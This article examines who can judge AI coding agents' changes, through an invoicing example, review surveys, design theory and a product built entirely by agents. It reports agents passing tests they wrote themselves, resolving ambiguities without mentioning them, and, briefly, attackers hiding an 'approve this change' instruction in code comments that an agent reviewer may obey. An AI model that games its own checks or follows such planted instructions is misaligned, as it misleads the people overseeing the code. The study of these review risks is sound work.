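# Who can judge an AI agent's code changes: human review, self-review and independent checks

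## How an agent's code is written, checked and merged

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before the change becomes part of the program. For most of the practice's history, both author and reviewer were people. Much code now comes from coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands in repeated steps until they judge a task done. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* puts AI's share of committed code (code saved into a project's history) at 65%, though Sonar sells code-checking tools and benefits from a high figure. Agents now review code too, and in many teams the agent that wrote a change, or another copy of it, also reviews it. The value of such a review depends on what the reviewer has to judge and how much the reviewer has in common with the author.

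### From an edit to a merge

Suppose a small company has an invoicing program that handles only dollars. The program is a collection of text files containing instructions, which assume throughout that amounts are in dollars. The company now has customers in Germany, so someone has to edit the files to make the program accept euros. A set of related edits is called a code change. On GitHub, a site where many teams keep their code, the author submits the change as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. The pull request compares the proposed text with the existing text and includes the discussion and the results of automated checks. Merging puts the edits into the shared copy of the code that everyone on the team works from.

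Many of the automated checks are tests, which are short pieces of code that run part of the program on a known input and compare the result with the one the test's author expected. A test for the euro change might create an invoice for 100 euros and check that the printed total reads "€100.00". If it reads "$100.00", the test fails. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to write down, and passing them is no evidence that those were the right cases. Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*, a copy of Google's guide for its reviewers, points out that tests do not test themselves and says a human must make sure they are valid.

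The next step is review, and Google's book on how its engineers work describes the usual process. The author uploads the change with a description, looks it over and sends it to one or more reviewers. They comment, and the author revises the change and uploads it again. This may take several rounds, until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Google requires this mark from another engineer for almost every change, however small. The book's reason is that a reviewer can give feedback free of the author's perspective, which even the best engineer cannot do alone.

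### The agent's loop

A coding agent enters this process as an author. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. The software around the model sends it a text containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times in one task, until the model replies with a final message. Programmers call this software, with its instructions and checks, a harness.

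Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a rival agent, gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might then run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The euro request would go much the same way. The agent searches the invoicing program for code that assumes dollars, edits it, runs the tests, finds that one total is wrong, corrects it and reruns the tests. When all the tests pass, it reports that the program now supports euros.

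Unless someone has arranged otherwise, the model itself decides when the work is finished. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude, the company's model, stops an ordinary task when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. So every agent already reviews its own work in a weak sense, because it has to form some view of the work to stop.

The other is that the text keeps growing. Bolin explains that each new message goes to the model together with all the earlier messages and tool calls. A model asked to "now review your change" therefore reads the change with the record of how it was made directly above it. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost at this point. If the user mentioned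 at the start that Swiss customers might follow the German ones, that remark could be gone by the time the agent checks its work.

### Does it work, and is it the right direction?

Suppose the agent found five places where the program assumes dollars: the printed invoice, the tax calculation, the monthly total, the payment reminder and the file that goes to the accountant. In each place, it added a special case for invoices in euros and left the handling of other invoices unchanged, and every test passes.

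A reviewer has to decide whether the change works, meaning that euro invoices come out right and dollar invoices still do. The reviewer also has to decide whether the change takes the system in the right direction. Design direction is where a series of changes is taking a system's structure and purpose.

Working programmers already keep these judgments apart. Under Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance*, reviewers check the design first and then check code quality in a separate pass. At Google, one engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it, while an owner of that part of the code decides whether it belongs there. The owner asks whether the code will be hard to maintain and whether it adds to the team's technical debt, the future work that today's shortcuts create. A third approval covers style, and one person often gives all three. Authors who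 own the code may give the owner's approval to their own changes, since they will have to maintain the code, but another engineer must always confirm that the changes are correct.

Whether the euro change is a mistake depends partly on whether the company adds more currencies. If it starts selling in Switzerland next year, someone must find all five places again and add a third case to each. Wherever they miss one, the Swiss invoice falls under "otherwise" and the program treats francs as dollars. The agent could instead have put everything about a currency, such as its symbol and tax treatment, into a single list that the rest of the program uses. Adding francs would then mean adding one entry. But that redesign changes more of the program and takes longer to check, and the company gets no use from the added flexibility if it never adds a third currency.

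Google's guide for reviewers, which calls overall design the most important thing to cover in a review, can support either verdict. It asks reviewers to be especially vigilant about over-engineering, and to have developers solve the problem they know they have now, not one they think might arise. It also tells reviewers not to accept changes that degrade the health of the code, since most systems become complex through many small changes that add up. A reviewer could therefore accept five special cases for one currency because they avoid over-engineering, or reject them because they begin to degrade the code. The right choice depends on whether a third currency is coming, which a reviewer can't learn from the code. The sales director may know, but it's possible that nobody does yet.

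### How author and reviewer come to share a loop

It helps to have names for the two roles. The generator is the model or agent that produces the work, and the evaluator is the model or agent that scores or criticises it and sends feedback. (A reviewer, whether a person or a model, is whoever decides if the change should be accepted.) Generator and evaluator share a loop when they have a conversation, a model, a specification or a set of criteria in common. Sharing comes in degrees, here from the closest to the loosest:

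- **The same reply.** The agent announces in one message that it has added euros and that the result is sound. No separate act of review takes place, and the verdict is simply the next few words after the description of the work.
- **The same conversation.** The user or the harness asks for a review after the edit. The model may reread the files and run the tests again, but its own plan and its reasons for the five special cases are still in the text that it works from.
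- **The same model in a new session.** The evaluator sees the change without the conversation that produced it, an arrangement known as fresh-context review. The training is the same, however, so a habit that led the model to write special cases could also lead it to approve of them.
- **A different model with the same specification and criteria.** This is cross-model review. The evaluator may have other habits, but if the specification reads "accept euros as well as dollars" and the criterion is that all tests pass, the second model has no more information about Switzerland than the first.

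Anthropic recommends having a second agent with fresh context review code, because it is "less biased and not influenced by the main agent's reasoning". How fresh the context is depends on the settings. A new Claude Code session starts without the old conversation, but it loads the project's standing instructions and any notes the agent saved automatically in earlier sessions. A subagent, which is a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task, also begins with an empty conversation, unless the user or the agent creates it as a fork, which receives a copy of the conversation so far. Claude Code can also run an evaluator model while the agent works. The user sets a goal, and each time the agent tries to stop, the evaluator checks whether the goal has been met and sends the agent back to work if it hasn't. Anthropic has also used a harness of three agents, one of them a dedicated evaluator.

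The agent may also write the tests or the evaluator's instructions, however independent the evaluator is. A freeCodeCamp handbook on reviewing AI-written pull requests describes an agent's change that worked and passed the tests "because the agent had also written tests against the new shape". The change broke a layering rule that the team had followed for years, and if it had been merged, the next agent could have copied it. The handbook says that the information needed to prevent such mistakes existed in the code, a chat thread or a senior engineer's head, but the agent did not have it. This is an easier case than one where the missing fact may not exist anywhere yet.

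Tests written by the agent that wrote the code can also hide plain errors. If the invoicing program has a sixth place that assumes dollars, such as a yearly summary, an agent that overlooked it while editing will probably not write a test for it either. All the tests then pass, and a reviewer in another session, or a different model, sees the same passing results.

### How common this is

The most direct figures come from a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the survey reached 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Only 26% were very confident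 that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey. The findings that teams can't keep up with review and that agents are checking their own work are close to a sales argument for a separate AI reviewer, so the numbers are best taken as rough, though not necessarily false. It is also unclear what the respondents behind the 47% figure had in mind, since the description fits both an agent rereading its work in the same conversation and a new session of the same product checking it.

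In GitHub's public records, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million pull requests by coding agents and found that 248,641 of them, or 8.8%, had received at least one review from an AI product. In 208,145 cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. They counted 40 of these same-product cases up to the end of March 2025 and 57,080 in the third quarter. About four fifths of the same-product total comes from GitHub's Copilot reviewing Copilot, so the total depends heavily on how one product works. Two reviews by the same product may also come from different models, since one product may run several models, and two products may run the same one. The 8.8% doesn't contradict LeadDev's 47%, because the survey asked whether organisations do this at all, while the GitHub count covers individual changes in public projects and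 misses any agent that leaves no signature.

In the LeadDev survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. Public records show less human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review on 61%, review by agents alone on 23% and some visible human part on 16%. The 61% may include changes that people reviewed, because a maintainer can read a change and approve it without leaving a comment. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, a human visibly took part in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. The content of the human comments differed, however. Commands to an agent, such as an order to fix something, made up 26% of human comments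 on agents' changes and under 2% of those on changes by people.

Manual review can also be superficial. In the LeadDev survey, 58% of respondents said that they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the architecture, as the euro change requires. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) attributes the strain on review to agents writing code far faster than anyone can read it. Review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. OpenAI has already had agents write all the code for one product.

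People disagree about whether a model judges its own work fairly, and whether a new session or a different model would notice what the author missed. They also disagree about whether people can still find the faults in code that arrives at this rate, and how much it has helped other professions to keep author and checker apart. Tests, execution and proofs might make some reviewers' opinions unnecessary, but none of them settles the example of the five special cases, which pass every test. It is an open question whether any person or model could tell today that those cases are a mistake.

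## The view that an agent cannot judge the direction of its own design

Suppose the user asks the agent that wrote the five special cases for euros whether they were a good idea. The agent can reread the files, rerun the tests and give a page of reasons. On one view none of this answers the question, because the agent has only the code and its own understanding of the request to go on. No single author sets this view out in full. Parts of it come from programmers who work with agents, and parts from papers on software design that are decades older. Together they make this argument:

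1. A design decision is good or bad relative to purposes and future changes that lie largely outside the code.
2. The agent's standard for judging its decision comes from the same reading of the task that produced the decision.
3. The agent's check of its own work therefore measures whether the decision agrees with that reading, and cannot show that the reading was wrong.

The conclusion applies only to the direction of the design. The agent can still find errors by running the program, such as "$100.00" printed on a euro invoice. Models may be too lenient towards their own work, but the argument does not depend on this bias and would apply equally to a perfectly fair agent.

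### Why running the program does not settle it

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the rotations alphabetically. In the conventional design, each step is a module, a part of the program that one person can work on separately. In the other design, each module hides one decision from the other modules, such as how the program stores the lines.

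Parnas pointed out that the two designs could be identical once assembled into a running program, in which case no test could distinguish them. They differ in how easy they are to change. If keeping all the lines in memory becomes impractical, a programmer has to alter every module of the conventional design but only one module of the other. A new input format, however, affects a single module in both. So Parnas's preference rests partly on a list of changes he thought likely, and he could not have got that list from either program.

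Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, made a similar point about single changes. A programmer can usually make a given modification in many correct ways, but some fit the program's "theory" and others are patches stuck onto it. Naur used "theory" to mean the understanding that lets programmers explain how each part of a program relates to the activity it serves, justify why the part is as it is, and respond well when the activity changes. He was also wary of building in flexibility for its own sake, because someone has to design, write and test it now, and its usefulness depends entirely on future events.

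The five special cases and the single list of currencies print the same invoices today. If the company plans to replace the whole program in six months, the special cases are probably the better choice even if Swiss customers are coming, because switching to the list would take more work than it could save in that time. The files don't show whether the company expects Swiss customers or plans to replace the program.

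### Where the agent's standard comes from

"Make the program accept euros" can mean that it should handle euros as well as dollars, or that it should stop assuming any particular currency. Suppose the agent takes it the first way and adds its five special cases. When the user asks for a review, the agent checks whether each of the five places handles both currencies and finds that they all do. It would have found the same thing if the company had wanted the program to stop assuming any particular currency.

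*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) uses notation to make this more exact. An implementation choice *a* meets a requirement *r* under premises *P* if the behaviour of *a* satisfies *r* given *P*. The premises can be the statements in the task description, *D*, but at time *t* the agent holds its own premises, *B*ₜ, which combine what it has taken from *D* with what it has concluded while working. So *a* can meet *r* under *B*ₜ but not under *D*, and an agent that checks *a* against *B*ₜ will find nothing wrong. In the paper's worked example, an agent had to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. The agent preferred to keep a certain error, although the task stated no such preference, and it then used its interpretation as a premise for later work. The result failed two of 69 tests, so the task counted as failed.

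Different agents can also interpret the same ambiguity differently. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), Codex and Claude Code received the same loosely worded instruction for testing a signal detector. Codex took it literally, drew its targets from the range of 7 to 50, and recorded one missed detection at 7.97. Claude Code interpreted it more conservatively and produced a cleaner but less demanding test. Neither agent flagged the ambiguity or asked about it. Each result was consistent with the agent's interpretation, and only people who had both results could see the disagreement.

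*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how far an agent's misreading carries over into its own tests. Ten agents built 73 software features in successive stages, and after each stage the researchers ran tests that the agents never saw. In 73.8% of stages, the agent finished with its own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so an agent that passed its own tests was barely more likely to pass the hidden ones. More thorough checks helped somewhat, but 45% of stages still failed even where the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion, partly because a test can cover the right behaviour and expect the wrong result.

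These figures also show a weakness in the argument. Wang and colleagues examined 60 cases in which an agent had covered every criterion, seen its own tests pass and still failed, although no earlier stage had failed. In 34 of them, a specification the agent had received stated the missed expectation outright. In 12, the expectation followed from the specifications, and in 14 it followed from the code the agent started with. The agent could have found all of these mistakes by rereading that material more carefully, so "cannot" is too strong for them. The third step is strictly true only when nothing the agent can consult would correct its reading, as with Switzerland.

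### Missing facts and missing authority

People use this argument to make two different claims. The contingent version is that the agent lacks context somebody could supply. This version holds only if the relevant facts exist somewhere and the agent neither has them nor goes and gets them. Somebody can remove the problem by telling the agent about the Swiss plan.

*Are Coding Agents Great Programmers?* (jiahanxie353, 2026) argues for a contingent version of this view, answering "not yet" on agents as designers. It describes agents as excellent at tactical programming, which solves the immediate task, but poor at strategic programming, which shapes a system for later change. They sometimes patch code they should redesign, and sometimes build a general solution before anyone has shown a need for it. The essay gives three causes: a model can take in only a limited amount of text, it gives more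 weight to nearby text than to distant parts of a system, and its training rewards predicting the next piece of text. The third is the least convincing, since developers also train agents on whole tasks. None of the three would stop an agent from using a one-line note about Switzerland in its instructions.

Agents could also ask about missing requirements. *SWE-Clar* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks in which an agent has to get them by questioning a client, played by another model, before it builds the software. It scores the clarification and the finished software separately. The clarification score depends on the client having a right answer to give, and a sales director who hasn't decided about Switzerland doesn't have one.

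The principled version of this view is that only the people who want a result can say whether it is what they want. This requires that the right direction depend at least partly on what those people want, that their word settle the matter while anyone else's is only a guess, and that the agent not be one of them. A more capable model or a longer memory makes no difference. An agent that had read every message the sales director wrote might predict the director's decision very well, perhaps better than the director could, but the company would still have to decide whether it wanted to pay for a third currency.

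Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, come close to this view when they write that only whoever wrote a request can judge a submission. Their experiments support a weaker claim, that an agent gains from facts it didn't generate itself. They ran ten agents through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before, and used hidden tests to decide whether each request succeeded. Telling the agent only that its work was wrong after each failed request, and allowing one attempt at repair, raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. For two of the models, they also repeated the message, and it took about three rounds to achieve what naming the failing tests achieved at once. But these facts came from a file of tests, with no requester judging the work at the time, and Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge that fixed tests do not measure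 what a user intends.

### What Morris, Zechner and Osmani leave to agents

Kief Morris, who works for the software consultancy Thoughtworks, gives the principled version of this view in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (2026). He divides software work into a "why loop" and a "how loop". In the why loop, people turn an idea into working software, learn from it and revise the idea. The how loop is the work of building the software, including its code, tests, tools and technical designs. Morris writes that people will run the why loop "because we're the ones who want what it produces".

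Morris is much more relaxed about the how loop. People can stay out of it, say what outcome they want and never look at the code. He objects that messy code costs money even when only agents read it, since they work faster and get stuck less in a clean codebase. People can instead stay in the loop and inspect every line, but agents produce code faster than anyone can inspect it. He prefers a middle position, which he calls being "on the loop", where people build and maintain the harness the agents work in. Faced with the five special cases, a person in the loop would rewrite them, while a person on the loop would change the instructions and checks that let them through, for instance by adding a rule that everything about a currency belongs in one place.

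Morris lets agents review the results of each step, recommend improvements to the harness, and score those recommendations for risk, cost and benefit. As confidence grows, people might let recommendations with certain scores take effect automatically. For standard work that a team does often, Morris suspects this will end up looking much like people being out of the loop. His view therefore leaves room for agents to judge design, most of which he places in the how loop. The euro example is awkward for his division between why and how, because the choice between special cases and a list is about how to build but depends on a fact about why.

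Mario Zechner worries that agents let small errors build up quickly before anyone notices. He created Pi, a framework for building agents, which Willison (2026) thinks gives his opinions considerable credibility. In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, Zechner (2026) starts from errors that are harmless one at a time, such as a useless function or duplicated code. People make these errors too, but slowly, and when the mess starts to cause problems, someone spends a few days cleaning it up. A group of agents isn't limited to human speed, and the people who would have noticed the problems have stopped looking at the code. They find out when they want a new feature and the code's structure no longer allows it. By then they can't trust the tests either, because agents wrote those as well.

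He attributes much of this to agents deciding locally. An agent doesn't see the whole program or the other agents' runs, and as the program grows, its searches find a smaller share of the relevant code. In the invoicing program, one agent might add the euro cases in March. Another, asked in June to improve the payment reminders, might miss the euro case already there and write a second way of formatting euros, and both changes would pass their tests.

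Zechner calls his evidence anecdotal, and the experiments support only part of it. Errors do compound unnoticed. Wang and colleagues found that agents passed the tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% after a failed one. In 94.9% of the stages following a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. But when Cuadron and Gupta had agents build on code that had passed its hidden tests, success on the next request was on average only about one percentage point lower on the agents' own code than on code by the projects' developers. That suggests undetected mistakes do more damage than clumsy structure, at least over 20 requests in Python projects, many of them small. It is weak evidence about a large system that agents have been extending for a year.

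Zechner advises writing by hand whatever gives a system its overall form, such as its architecture and the interfaces between its parts, and letting agents generate no more code per day than people can review. He accepts an agent evaluating its own work when the task doesn't require understanding the whole system, nobody's life or revenue depends on the result, and a person makes the final check. His example is reducing a program's startup time, which the agent can measure itself, although it will ignore whatever the measurement leaves out. He heads this advice "for now, I think", so he treats it as provisional.

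Two months after tracing the strain on review to the speed of agents, Addy Osmani argued in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026) that human judgment moves to the two ends of the software factory. By a software factory he means a repeatable loop around software work. Before the agents start, people decide what the product is for, what shape the system should have and how good it must be. Afterwards, they decide whether the evidence is sufficient, what risks remain and who answers for the result. In between, he would remove people wherever automated checks, such as type checks, tests, security scans and architecture rules, give faster and more deterministic signals. He also has agents sort through incoming pull requests on his own projects.

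One of Osmani's examples has the same form as the euro case. A user asks an agent to add GitHub as a way of signing in. The screen has room for only three sign-in services, so the agent drops one that customers wanted, and all the tests pass. In another example, Osmani himself merged a feature for marking favourites because it passed its tests and seemed fine in the browser. A few days later he couldn't explain how it worked, so it's hard to say that he had judged the change when he approved it.

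Osmani's sample instructions require an agent to list any decision that a human still needs to make. This is sensible, but it relies on the agent to recognise such decisions. In the gravitational-wave study, each of the two agents made such a decision without mentioning it.

### Whether people are in a better position

The obvious objection is that human authors also judge by their own reading of a task. In the same 1972 paper, Parnas conceded that his preferred design unnecessarily specified an order for the rotated lines, which he called a design error revealed by hindsight. Osmani once typed a request for a dark colour scheme into the session for the wrong project. The second and third steps of the argument apply to any author, which is one reason Google asks for a second engineer.

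The best reply is that people's readings get corrected by things that happen outside the task. A programmer at the invoicing company hears about Switzerland over lunch, or is still there next year when someone has to find all five places again. Agents mostly don't get these corrections. Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, argues that agents do have a theory of a program in Naur's sense, since their logs show them forming hypotheses about how a system works and testing them. But they can't keep the theory, and have to rebuild it every time they start. Goedecke says that he discards about 80% of what his agents produce after a quick comparison with his own picture of the system, and that about 10% ends up in a pull request. This is one programmer's estimate, and some of what he discards will be a matter of taste, but it's what one would expect if he had retained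 an understanding of the system that the agents had not. A freelancer hired for a single afternoon would be in much the same position as the agents.

Human reviewers can't know how a design will turn out either. Rachel Laycock of Thoughtworks, whose essay appears in Martin Fowler's *Recent Changes* (2026), defends experienced developers who hesitate to leave all the coding to agents, but she doesn't claim they can foresee where that will lead. She repeats Fowler's remark that nobody will know whether a system built mostly by agents works until it has run for a while and survived a few rounds of change. She values senior people for questioning the premise, or for recognising something that went wrong ten years ago. A model has been trained on accounts of a great many past failures, so this kind of experience can't be the whole difference between it and a senior developer. How well anyone's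 forecasts about design hold up has to be measured.

A better answer is that part of what looks like a forecast is really a decision. The sales director can't know what the franc will do next year, but can rule out Swiss customers until 2029, which would make the five special cases right. Neither an agent nor a human reviewer junior to the director can gain that power by reading more. The principled version of the view therefore separates those who own a result from everyone else, including most programmers as well as the agent. A company can also delegate the decision by telling an engineer or an agent to spend up to two days on flexibility as they see fit. Within that limit, the agent's choice would count as the company's. Someone would still have to answer for the limit, and as Osmani remarks, "the agent wrote it" is no defence when a system fails.

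### Whether writing it down is enough

If the agent lacks context, people can write it down. One sentence about Switzerland in the project's standing instructions would have been enough. Teams can write down standards as well as facts. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), says that the company applies automatic style rules, tests, and automated reviews and restructuring to code written by Claude, and that without them the result can be hard to maintain. Matteo Vaccari, whose argument Fowler summarises, proposes that developers act as the agents' customers and put what they want into human-readable test data, where those requirements are easier to protect from unexpected changes by agents.

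Naur used an example to argue against relying on documents. One group of programmers, A, had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into a form a computer can run, and another group, B, wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B was highly motivated and had the annotated program text, full documentation and written discussions of the design. But in several major instances it proposed additions that ignored facilities the documentation described at length, and that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the compiler's structure. Group A saw this instantly and could suggest simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible but no longer useful.

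Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild the theory of a program from its documentation alone. Goedecke agrees that documents can't fully capture a theory, but he thinks Naur's advice to rewrite a program from scratch once everyone who built it has left goes a little too far, at least for large programs. The compiler story is a single case, and it is about people. An agent can reread all the documentation before every change, which few people would do. But Wang and colleagues' agents often missed expectations stated in specifications they had been given.

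Somebody also has to know what to write. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* describes a specification as a starting hypothesis, because people discover many of the real constraints and trade-offs only while building the system. At the invoicing company, nobody would think to mention Swiss sales in the notes on the invoicing program until the euro change made them matter. Laycock describes an experiment at Thoughtworks in which a team spent a week building an airline application with agents writing all the code. The team estimated that it spent about two thirds of its time at a whiteboard, working out the subject matter, drawing boundaries between parts of the system and deciding what should happen next, and about a third on the harness. Writing down the context took much of the time that writing code used to take, and it still required the human judgment that the written context was supposed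 to replace.

The remaining claim is about agents as people now use them, and it depends on limitations that could change. Agents start most tasks with no memory of how their earlier designs turned out. They often resolve an ambiguity without mentioning it, then test their work against their own interpretation. They do this so quickly that much more work can depend on the result before anyone reviews it. Better memory and a habit of asking would weaken each part of this claim. An agent that stopped at the second special case to ask whether a third currency was likely would have done as much as any programmer could from the code alone, and the sales director would still have to answer the question.

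## The view that agents should replace human reviewers

Most code changes fix a bug, update a library or add a small feature, and don't depend on a pending business decision. One view is that no person needs to read them. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that agents can serve every goal of code review, that having people check agents' code only appears to provide assurance, and that the drawbacks of mandatory human review now outweigh its benefits. The paper draws on earlier studies and presents no new experiment.

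### Monperrus's case

Monperrus takes four goals of review from earlier research at Microsoft: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing. On defects, he argues that a person reads the edited lines, while an agent can take in the whole file, the tests, the history of every function the change touches and the project's documentation. When an agent finds a fault, it can also write a fix and rerun the tests, and it can do this at any hour. Automatic formatters already enforce much of a project's style, and agents can add checks such as consistent naming. Agents can also write explanations and update the documentation whenever a change merges, which he considers a more reliable way to spread knowledge than a busy colleague's incidental remarks.

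The case is weaker for the goals that concern people. Monperrus promises to cover all four goals but discusses security instead of team awareness. An agent's explanation helps a team only if somebody reads it, and Monperrus concedes that teams may lose the informal conversations through which they share unwritten knowledge. He recommends pair programming and mentoring to make up for this.

His evidence on defects also has a gap. Much of it comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents resolve real issues from Python projects. The best score rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years, but somebody had already noticed and described the problems the agents were fixing, while a reviewer has to notice them in a change that may look fine.

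Monperrus also objects to the usual compromise, in which agents write the code and people must approve it. A model can produce hundreds of lines that are plausible and consistent with one another but contain subtle errors, and he thinks a person reading them on a screen will struggle to catch these errors. He argues that the person then approves the change because it looks right and the tests pass. His source for this is an article from 2015, long before agents wrote code, and only experiments on reviewers can show how often it happens. He also argues, as Osmani does, that people can't read code as fast as agents write it. Kerner reports that half of the respondents to the LeadDev survey saw pull requests per developer rise by at least 25% after they adopted AI coding tools, which is consistent with this argument.

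Once an agent has reviewed a change, a human review is worth adding only if the faults that the agent missed and the person would catch would do enough harm, on average, to outweigh the time and delay. Monperrus says that human review takes 10 to 15% of developers' working hours in large organisations and adds waits that routinely exceed 24 hours. He says that its benefit shrinks as agents improve, while the time and delay stay the same and already outweigh the benefit. That last claim is his judgment, because he doesn't estimate how many faults only a person would catch or how much harm they would do.

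Monperrus would have an independent agent review each agent's change, with people stepping in when an agent is uncertain or the risk passes a set threshold. People would still review high-risk changes, novel architecture choices and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. In his conclusion he adds changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". The choice between five special cases and a list of currencies belongs in that group, but it's hard to see how anyone would recognize that. An agent that hasn't been told about Switzerland would see a small feature with passing tests, which is the kind of change Monperrus would let agents approve alone.

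Monperrus also answers objections to replacing human reviewers. One is that a person who is unsure about a change will usually say so, whereas a model may approve it without comment. He therefore wants several agents to agree before a change merges, and wants developers to train agents to admit uncertainty. He accepts that a model may overlook the same weaknesses it tends to write, and suggests specialised models for security. He has no full answer to attackers who hide an instruction to approve their change in a code comment. Unlike a human reviewer, an agent may follow such an instruction.

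His reply about architecture is the most relevant to design direction. He says that reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on surface defects and style, and that design documents and dedicated architecture reviews are better places to keep a system coherent. If that's right, taking people out of ordinary review loses little judgment about design, though that judgment still has to happen somewhere.

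### Laycock and Houck on what review is for

Rachel Laycock of Thoughtworks disagreed about code review with Brian Houck of DX, a company that studies developer productivity, when they were on a panel together. Houck gave his side in DX's *what are code reviews even for*, and Laycock answered in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026).

Houck relies on a Microsoft study in which most developers named finding defects as a main reason for review, although only 14% of review comments concerned defects. More than half of the developers said they used reviews to explore alternative solutions. He concludes that the most valuable product of review is a team's shared understanding of its system. An automated reviewer may review a change well without anyone on the team learning why the program works as it does. The team then discovers this gap in its understanding months later, during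 an outage or a redesign.

Houck isn't against automation. He describes RADAR, a system at Meta that had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. Developers later reverted (undid) RADAR's changes about a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. Some of the difference, possibly most of it, arises because Meta gives RADAR only changes of low to medium risk and sends the riskier ones to people. Houck adds that the team behind RADAR acknowledges that knowledge transfer could suffer as automation expands.

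Laycock agrees that understanding matters but questions why a team should wait until the code is finished to develop that understanding. The team can compare solutions before implementing one, and juniors can learn how experienced engineers think by working on problems with them. To keep the architecture consistent, the team can design it as a group and then write fitness functions, which are automated checks that the code follows a structural rule. People would still review by exception, for instance when a change alters the basic architecture, crosses a sensitive security boundary or leaves the team unsure.

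At the invoicing company, the easiest time to ask whether other currencies might follow would have been in a conversation before any coding. A reviewer who asks after the agent has written five special cases is asking for the work to be redone. But a one-line request typed to an agent on a busy afternoon doesn't usually get a design session, and mandatory review at least happens every time. Houck worries that a series of individually reasonable decisions to skip a review could together remove one of the main ways a team learns about its own code. Neither he nor Laycock has data on whether teams that give up mandatory review do more pairing and joint design.

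Laycock's position supports only part of Monperrus's. She would stop requiring a person to inspect every change, but she doesn't want an agent "pretending to be the human reviewer" just to speed up the same process. She thinks that automates the routine of review without asking what it was for.

### A product that agents wrote and reviewed

OpenAI has tried something close to Monperrus's proposal. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team that started with an empty project in late August 2025 and allowed no human-written code. Five months later the project held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents for most of this work, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.

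An engineer describes a task and starts Codex. Codex makes the change, reviews it, and requests specific reviews from other agents, some on the same machine and some in the cloud. It responds to their comments, revises the change and repeats the process until all the agent reviewers approve. People may review a pull request but don't have to. Agents often merge their own changes, and few checks can block a merge, because the team thinks waiting would hold up too much work and mistakes are easy to correct. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible where changes arrive slowly.

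People decided what to work on, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the results. When an agent got stuck, an engineer worked out what it was missing, such as a tool or documentation, and had Codex add it. They also set the structure of the system early. Each area of the product has the same layers, and code in one layer may depend only on certain others. Automated checks, which Laycock would call fitness functions, reject code that breaks these rules.

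This didn't keep the code tidy. Codex copied the patterns it found in the project, including poor ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". That stopped being feasible as the code grew. The engineers then wrote "golden principles" into the project, for example that agents should use shared helper packages instead of writing their own helpers each time. Agents now scan the code regularly for violations and open small pull requests to correct them. Most of these take a person less than a minute to review.

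A golden principle of that kind would probably have produced the single list of currencies whether or not a third currency was coming. A rule saves people a lot of attention by letting them settle a type of decision once, but the agent also applies it in cases where the rule is wrong.

The experiment shows that a small team can build and run a real product this way. It is much weaker evidence that agents review as well as people, because Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults reached users or compare the project with a similar one under human review. The product was also an internal beta with outside testers, and no large public depended on it. Lopopolo adds that the team doesn't know how architectural coherence will develop over years in a system written entirely by agents. Some programmers have adopted the approach with similar reservations. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026)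 writes that it isn't safe to stop reading code, but he has made it a rule in his own work to read none of it and to rely on tests, guardrails and monitoring.

### The bugs agents find and the bugs maintainers fix

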